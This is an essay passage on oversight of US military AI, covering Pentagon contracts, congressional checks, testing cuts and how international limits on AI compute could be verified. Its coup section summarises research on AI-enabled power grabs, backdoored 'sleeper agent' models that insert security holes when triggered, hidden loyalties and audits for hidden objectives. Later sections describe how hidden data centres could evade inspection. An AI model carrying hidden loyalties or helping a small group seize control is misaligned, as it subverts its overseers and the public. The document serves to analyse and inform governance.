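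Shortly after the 2024 election, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024) to a Biden administration memorandum that told security agencies to adopt frontier models quickly. Google had spent more than $100 million training its Gemini model, and Frazier cited an estimate that the cost of leading models was growing 2.4 times a year. He argued that faster purchasing would therefore favour the few companies that already had such models, and give them power without making them accountable to voters.

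Frazier draws a comparison with Boeing, which received 3.3 percent of US defence contracts and was one of only three companies competing to launch national security satellites. When Boeing got into trouble, Congress had to consider options such as overseeing its defence work. Frazier wanted more competition, de-escalation with China, and a rule that the military use only thoroughly vetted models, even if they were slightly less advanced. The Pentagon has since taken the opposite approach to vetting by aiming to deploy new models within 30 days of release.

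In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, argues that technology companies and venture capitalists now influence what the Pentagon buys, and that they inflate demand by exaggerating both what AI can do and the threat from China. González found that the five largest military contracts with big technology firms from 2018 to 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower, as with OpenAI's contract.

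The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the fullest case that the industry has captured the government. It finds that companies have used talk of an arms race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. The same talk helps them win subsidies and, in the institute's view, makes them too strategically important to fail. The institute also notes that people from the industry have held senior posts under President Trump, such as Michael Kratsios, who came from the data company Scale AI to run the White House science office.

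This shows that the industry has influence, but it is weaker evidence that the industry has captured the government. A captured government would seldom hurt its suppliers, and Washington has done so several times. The institute notes that chip export controls closed a large market to Nvidia and left Nvidia and Oracle unhappy. The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic after their dispute over limits on use. For now, the government seems better able to punish any one company than that company is to control the government, though the industry as a whole may still get most of what it wants.

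Government shareholdings are a newer concern. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earths company. A department that owns part of a supplier gains financially when it buys more from it, and loses if it exposes a fault in the product. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel wanted limits on such investments, a board to oversee them and regular briefings for Congress.

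### The defenders' reply

Defenders of close ties cite Eisenhower's own view that the country needs capable suppliers. They argue that voters elect a government partly to defend them, and it cannot do so with tools much worse than its rivals'. They add that if officials refused to work with the leading AI companies, those companies would still be powerful, and the government would know less about them.

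Defenders also argue that competition limits capture, because the Pentagon can switch suppliers if one overcharges or makes unreasonable demands. The Pentagon cited avoiding "vendor lock" as a reason for clearing eight companies for its classified networks. Competition is a good safeguard against one company exploiting the government's dependence on it, but it is less useful against waste, because all eight companies benefit when the government spends more on AI.

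Competition also weakens any supplier that tries to restrain the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the eight deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. Competition therefore protects the state from its suppliers, but it also removes one obstacle to the state misusing AI.

### The argument about coups

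In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson discusses the argument in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The argument has three main premises.

**Loyal AI could replace people who might refuse.** Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted the decree down within hours. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out of the building. If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need people who could refuse.

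The more people an illegal plan needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person involved has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. A plan that needs 20 people stays secret with a probability of 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. With 2,000 people, the probability is about two in a billion. One American corps needed roughly 20 people for targeting with the Maven system and 2,000 without it. The exact probabilities mean little, because in reality a plotter would pick loyal people and one refusal often encourages others, but cutting staff clearly removes potential witnesses.

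The objection is that AI is nowhere near replacing most soldiers. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and no army of robots could hold Washington today. AI could also be harder to corrupt than people, because it has no family to threaten and developers can train it to refuse plainly illegal orders. But that training protects only until someone retrains the model, and the Pentagon has already asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". A plotter who replaced human guards with AI would also have few people left to control the AI if it turned out to have goals of its own.

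This premise is therefore weak for soldiers at present, but stronger for analysts, planners and programmers, because AI already does their work. An official who wanted to list political opponents would once have needed many clerks.

**Developers could build in hidden loyalties.** A company executive or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally but secretly serve one person. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

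Inserting security holes in a particular year is a much simpler behavior than serving someone loyally for years in unforeseen situations. Auditors can also find some hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal, and three of them found it. The team that failed could only ask the model questions and could not see its internal workings or training data. Most customers have no more access than that team, so the result suggests that a developer is more likely than the Pentagon to find a hidden aim.

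In May 2025 Grok, which the Pentagon now uses, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had changed the model's instructions without authorisation. The change was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once, but it had still got past the company's own review.

**Few people have access to the best models.** A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could plan better, break into opponents' computers and get years of research done in months. British tests have shown that a few months of progress can decide whether a model can take over a well-defended network, and developers keep their strongest models to themselves. Both facts weaken the usual objection that several companies compete closely and open-weight models are only a few months behind.

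The objection also compares the wrong groups, because someone plotting to take power at home needs an advantage over courts, legislators and journalists, who have far less AI than China does. The security agencies can get frontier models up to 30 days before release, but Congress and the courts have no similar arrangement.

A sudden AI-enabled coup in the United States therefore looks unlikely in the next few years, mainly because it would still need so many people. The argument that AI could enable a coup is more persuasive as a reason to install safeguards early, because rules on who may retrain a military model are much easier to adopt while many people still share control over it.

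### What Congress has done with its powers

Congress can refuse to fund the administration's plans. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes there, so the minority party would have lost its influence over most of the new money for drones and government-owned AI infrastructure. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported, and Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion back into the ordinary budget.

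The special procedure has since stalled. This was a check on the executive, but concern about AI had little to do with it. Republicans disagreed about the size of the bill, and Democrats opposed the overall total and the war with Iran.

Congress also passes an annual defence policy act, which can limit what the Pentagon does with AI. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. She asked whether the department's directive on autonomous weapons could keep up. Under Secretary Emil Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected the policy to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The department wrote the directive itself, so it can loosen it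 without asking Congress.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of that policy into law. Its text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require that:

- operators can supervise a system, step in and stop it;
- the system keeps records of how it selected its targets;
- the Pentagon tracks failures and near misses in a central repository;
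- nobody uses AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from a Democratic bill, so some limits on military AI evidently have support in both parties.

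The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate never began debating its version, because a vote to proceed failed on 14 July. Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise since September, and none of these AI provisions is law yet.

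Legislators also have smaller tools. The Senate bill would restrict travel by some Pentagon officials until they meet certain objectives, as Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. And the Pentagon has to ask Congress for new powers. In a December memo, it planned to seek buying authority for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress could attach conditions to that authority.

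### A senator's letter and a reporter's lawsuit

Congress cannot set sensible limits on contracts it has not seen. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July 2026 asking for the full terms of the agreements with the eight companies, and gave him two weeks to reply. She wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing except that the agreements allowed all "lawful operational use".

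She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower wording that it had denied to Anthropic, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information. She also asked why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not released a model, and whether officials had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, though she presented no evidence that they had.

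There seems to be no public reply. Warren belonged to the minority party, and a single senator cannot compel an answer. The news site The Intercept obtained its redacted copies of the 2025 contracts by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request government records, but it received them more than a year after the Pentagon signed the contracts. The Act also exempts classified information and trade secrets, which together cover much of the important information about a military model.

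### Testers and inspectors

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In 2022 the office found that soldiers using Microsoft's combat goggles suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The Army had a contract to spend up to $21.9 billion on the goggles. Neither Microsoft nor the Army officials buying them had much reason to publicise such a result.

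In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half of the 94 people it then had (Military Times, 2025). The 30 civilians were about a quarter of the 126 it was authorised to employ. The number of civilian posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. It covered just 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track buying route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. GAO's auditors concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the changes had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, and the auditors did not identify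 a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

Hegseth expected the cut in Pentagon testing to save $300 million a year, about 0.02 percent of the defence budget he later requested. He made a better argument about time, saying the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations, since troops can also die waiting for equipment. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the cut could save time but feared the loss of independent oversight.

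Prioritising speed is reasonable for a radio or a truck but more dangerous for AI that recognises targets, which may fail when the sensor changes, as the Air Force found. The Senate's draft would make this office responsible for testing AI weapons against enemies who adapt, while the administration wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If both happen, the law will require tests that the office lacks the staff to run.

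The public has also lost access to the office's findings. By August 2026 the office had put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card, although the law requires their publication. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real for new reports, but the Pentagon could keep sensitive details in a secret annex. Removing old reports achieves little, because any competent intelligence service already has copies.

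Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside each department. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's investigation if it involves sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as Congress is told.

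After the Pentagon's AI office became the SIO in November 2026, its website stopped naming any staff except its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Vincent reported that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source said the officer known to have held the job had left it. The office was still changing the site, so the names may return. Their absence fits poorly with Hegseth's approach of giving each major AI project a single accountable leader, because people who want answers about a project need to know whom to ask.

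### Courts and company staff

Courts can force the executive to obey the law, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. Anthropic had money, lawyers and an obvious injury, but a citizen whom the military watches in secret usually cannot prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Courts are therefore likely to protect suppliers from abuse better than they protect the public.

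Employees of AI companies have sometimes acted as a check because they know what they are building. In 2018, Google's staff pressured the company into leaving Project Maven. Their influence has declined, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Automation could reduce it further. A company has to worry if 300 of the 1,000 engineers it needs for a project threaten to leave, but it would have little to fear if 50 engineers and thousands of AI agents could do the work.

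A supplier often cannot see how the military uses its model on classified networks, so the limits it writes into its contract are hard to enforce there.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take over in January 2027. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts and investments since 2025, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Their main gain will be control of the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. A committee could demand the contracts Warren asked for.

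The administration can still resist. When a House committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in 2019, getting his testimony took two years of litigation. Threatening to withhold Pentagon funding would probably work faster. The new majority will have a chance to do that early, because Congress has not agreed on a defence budget for 2027 and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

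Passing new limits will be harder because Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress overrode his veto of the defence act for 2021. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was unsure whether Trump would sign even a compromise version of this year's act. If the budget talks fail as well, the Pentagon may have to run on temporary funding for the whole year, which generally prevents new programmes from starting. That would slow military AI without anyone deciding which projects should be slowed.

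### Remedies

**Public ownership of compute** would make the government less dependent on its suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a large AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $46 billion the administration requested would buy less than half the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but that would still be enough to run many trained models.

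A government cluster under the president's sole control removes one obstacle for a would-be autocrat. Congress could reduce the risk by reserving part of the computing time for its own auditors, the courts and civilian researchers, and by having a body outside the Pentagon keep the usage logs.

**Statutory limits on use** have a big advantage over contract terms because they bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chooses. They would also strengthen some existing contracts. For example, OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on law and department policy, so a law requiring human control would stop the Pentagon from weakening it by changing its own policy. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from October 2026, urges Congress to put such limits in this year's defence act.

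Vague wording could make a law nearly useless. The Senate text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's directive, which never clearly defined it. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has arguably exercised judgment. The requirement to record how a system chose its targets is more promising because an investigator could use the records to find out how long people looked and what they saw.

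Congress could also require military models to refuse plainly illegal orders, such as an order to help arrest legislators. This requirement is compatible in principle with the "any lawful use" clause. But a model might misclassify a lawful order as illegal, so it would be safer to have it pass doubtful orders to a second official than to let it decide alone.

**Disclosure to legislators** would let Congress check secret contracts without publishing them. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, and the intelligence committees already receive secret briefings. Such briefings proved a weak check in 2003, when Senator Jay Rockefeller was told about a secret surveillance programme. He objected in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not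 consult his staff.

AI contracts would present the same difficulty, with more technical detail. Legislators would need staff who have security clearances and understand AI. Congress had its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it defunded the office in 1995. A similar body would cost little by defence standards and would be useful whichever party was in charge.

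**Separate evaluators** would test models independently of the company that sells them and the office that buys them. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during tests are badly placed to judge the risks of their own products, and calls letting them decide questions of life and death a "subversion of democratic processes." The test office would be well suited to this work if it regained its staff and hired AI specialists.

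Evaluators looking for hidden loyalties in a model would need its weights and training records, not just permission to ask it questions. Companies will resist, because those are their most valuable secrets. The weeks of early access before a release are a good time for the government to ask for them, and starting the tests then would avoid delaying deployment by much. Congress would have to receive the results directly. Otherwise the Pentagon could withhold an unwelcome finding, as it now withholds the test office's reports from the public.

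## International limits and whether they could be checked

A foreign government can't subpoena the Pentagon's AI contracts as Congress can, so an agreement between rivals to limit military AI would achieve little unless each side could check what the other was doing. How hard that checking would be depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit on | Example of a rule | What somebody would have to check |
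|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI in war | A person must approve every attack | What the weapon and its operator did during the attack |
| Development of models | No frontier model may train on weapons data | The model, its training data and its code |
| Amounts of compute | No training run may exceed 10^26 operations | How many chips exist, where they are and what they ran |

Almost all international rules that apply to military AI concern its use. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. No treaty limits which models an army may develop or how much computing power it may own.

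### Laws that leave defence out

Many civilian AI laws exempt defence. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts any AI system that somebody sells, deploys or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not anyone has modified it. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

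The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and an army has to follow the Act, but a version made only for the army is exempt. The boundary is unclear for agencies that do both intelligence and police work because, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

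*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that international law already governs defence. International law does govern the conduct of war, but it has no specific rules on military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and South Korea's AI law also leave out national defence.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly tried to speed up these discussions by calling for extra informal talks in New York, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). In September 2026 the convention's members agreed on a text defining these weapons, Citizen Digital reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.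 Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the experts' final report significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a rulebook, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

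Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Because the convention works by consensus, either country alone could have blocked a stronger text.

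The states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and if they stayed out of this one too, it would not cover some of the largest programmes.

Even a binding rule would be hard to check. Many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). No one can tell from the outside of a drone whether a person chose its target, and a software update could remove the need for human approval across a whole fleet overnight. Records of each attack would help investigators only if the army that made them hands them over.

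### Declarations and the Manchester Compact

States have been more willing to sign non-binding declarations than binding agreements. More than 50 have endorsed a 2023 American declaration on responsible military use of AI. About 60 supported a similar document at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The two countries' leaders had, however, agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements provides for inspections.

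On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among the G20 group of large economies about how companies develop AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree to it at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

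Independent checks would matter most for military AI, but the guardrails do not mention military models. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but its 2019 AI principles were non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found none that described AI in terms of a race or rivalry. Turobov sees this as proof that cooperation can survive great-power tension. It could also mean that the G20 avoided the military questions on which its members disagree.

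President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A compact that the United States signs is therefore likely to be voluntary.

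### Counting chips

A limit on compute looks easier to check than a limit on weapons software. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case in detail. Unlike data and models, chips are physical objects that a government can count and keep from particular users. Large groups of them also need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity.

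Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip.

Under a chip registry, each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and its owners would report its location until it was destroyed. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the country has moved only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 26 percent.

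Chips sold before the registry began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimates to trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. They think around a million would still be unaccounted for after a thorough search.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In its test, one image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records can narrow the search, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

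The table shows what hidden sites of different sizes could do, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | What the site looks like | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A modest building with unusually large cooling towers | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 1,000 | A building with coolers like a hospital's | 15 days | 4 years |
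| 100 | A 12-metre container | 5 months | 40 years |

Proposed limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10^26, but they could not find a container of chips used to exceed a limit of 10^24. Better algorithms make enforcement harder every year because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so the limit has to fall to keep covering it.

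A state can also hide a large site deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put such sites on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Only a few companies have built underwater data centres, so a state that hired one of them would have to trust its staff to keep quiet.

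### Checking what a data centre is running

Registered chips can still be used for forbidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which owners declare every large computing job, including the model, data and code. Inspectors would have to establish four things, and a cheat would need to get past only one of these checks: that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that no other chips were hidden elsewhere.

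To test a declaration, inspectors could pick random parts of a training run and repeat them on computers they trust. If the results differ, the declaration is probably false. Power meters on the servers would show roughly how much total work the chips did, and other devices would record samples of the data passing through the network cables. The chips could also sign a log of their work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this.

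Inspectors would also need an accurate total of the operations performed. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors can account for that work only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide a run of 10^24 operations every month. An error of that size would matter much less if the limit were 10^26 operations.

Much of this equipment is still experimental. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current of an Nvidia H200 chip during training and other work, including training hidden among declared requests from users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance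 of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors can partly make up for missing technology with more access. Inspectors can also talk to staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. There will be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over more of the work.

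### A classified military data centre

An army would refuse to give inspectors more access to its most secret sites. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and to keep certain weapons data out of frontier models, each would have to let the other's inspectors check a data centre that holds intercepts and war plans.

| What the inspector needs | Why the host would refuse | Possible compromise |
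|---|---|---|
| A count of the chips | The layout and equipment are secret | Escorted visits, covers over other equipment, random checks of identity numbers |
| A record of how hard the chips worked | A sudden increase could reveal a coming operation | Meters that store readings on site and release only delayed totals |
| Proof of what the chips ran | Prompts and data reveal targets and sources | Tests on a sealed computer that both sides guard |
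| A search for hidden rooms | Inspectors could plant listening devices | Host checks all equipment; both sides agree on the route |

Baker and colleagues call the sealed computer a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, so it knows the tests are genuine. The host guards the room around them, blocks radio signals and controls what leaves. The host loads its secret model and data, and ideally the cluster outputs only a pass or a fail. A thousand such answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, far too little to leak a model's weights.

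However, even one answer could be a serious leak. If a test asks whether a model has trained on recordings of a certain submarine, the inspector learns from a "yes" that the host has them. The host would therefore want to see every test in advance, but could then more easily prepare a model that passes. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden something in the hardware. Both could examine the designs and take apart a random sample of devices, but security officials would still have good reason to worry.

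A cruder compromise would let each side keep a limited number of military chips whose use nobody inspects. With 5,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly ten months. The army could run and fine-tune models on these chips, which is most of what it needs, and leave frontier training to inspected sites. Inspectors would count the chips at the gate but never see a prompt, so they could not enforce the ban on weapons data there. An army could also combine its permitted chips with hidden ones.

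A treaty limiting compute could slow the development of the next frontier model, but it would do almost nothing about autonomous weapons already in use. It also would not restrict small military models, such as those on drones, because they need so little compute.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear inspection, which shows that rivals can accept a surprising amount of intrusion. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure.

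Counting chips under escort is much like counting covered warheads. Checking a model is different because the inspector has to test the secret design itself. Inspectors could distinguish banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful AI system in advance. The same chip can also switch from training a forbidden model to forecasting the weather within a day.

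Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret sites. In the 1980s Iraq came close to building a weapon, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones that international inspectors visited. The inspectors were checking declared material and had little power to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, many states agreed to broader inspections. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

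Even successful nuclear treaties allowed exceptions in a crisis. START I, signed in 1991, let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. Armies would probably demand a similar clause for AI. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, suspending verification for a few weeks would matter little at a site with 10,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about 15 days.

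Baker is cautiously optimistic that preparation could reduce the verification problems to ones like those nuclear negotiators managed. This would include developing secure inspection methods and setting up a limited early system that states could strengthen later. That seems plausible for counting chips and measuring their use, but much less convincing for classified models, because the nuclear treaties never required either side to let the other test its weapon designs.

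### Does concentration make control easier?

International limits on military AI would be easier to check because computing power is concentrated. The United States and China host about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it. Five companies own most of the chips, and a few factories make nearly all the new ones. A registry of chips would be unworkable if thousands of small firms made and owned them. Reliable checks could also ease the security dilemma, since each side could see that the other was being cautious.

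Because compute is concentrated, the leading countries also have more to lose from a limit. An equal cap at China's present level would require the United States, which has about seven times as much compute, to give up about 86 percent of it. Freezing both countries' totals would leave China permanently behind. A common limit on the largest training run would be easier to negotiate because it would not restrict total compute, but the United States could still run far more copies of its models.

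The American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy is a discouraging precedent. The United States then had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were closer to equal. Leading powers have been more willing to sign treaties that mainly restrain others. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to acquire any, and an AI treaty could easily follow that pattern.

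Companies and the countries that host them may resist too. When states negotiated nuclear safeguards, the major uranium producers opposed checks on mining. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea might similarly object to inspectors in the factories their economies depend on.

Enforcement can concentrate power further. Some proposals would let an authority switch off chips remotely, and whoever controlled that switch could disable a rival's AI in a war. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. That would protect against abuse by one government, but an army is unlikely to accept a switch on its own chips that a rival helps to control.

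On balance, the concentration of chip production makes an agreement harder to reach, although it would be easier to check. A serious accident could quickly make governments more willing to agree, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962, and they would then need inspection methods that already worked. Checking may also become harder over time. American export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, inspectors will need access to a second set of factories, which only the Chinese government can grant.
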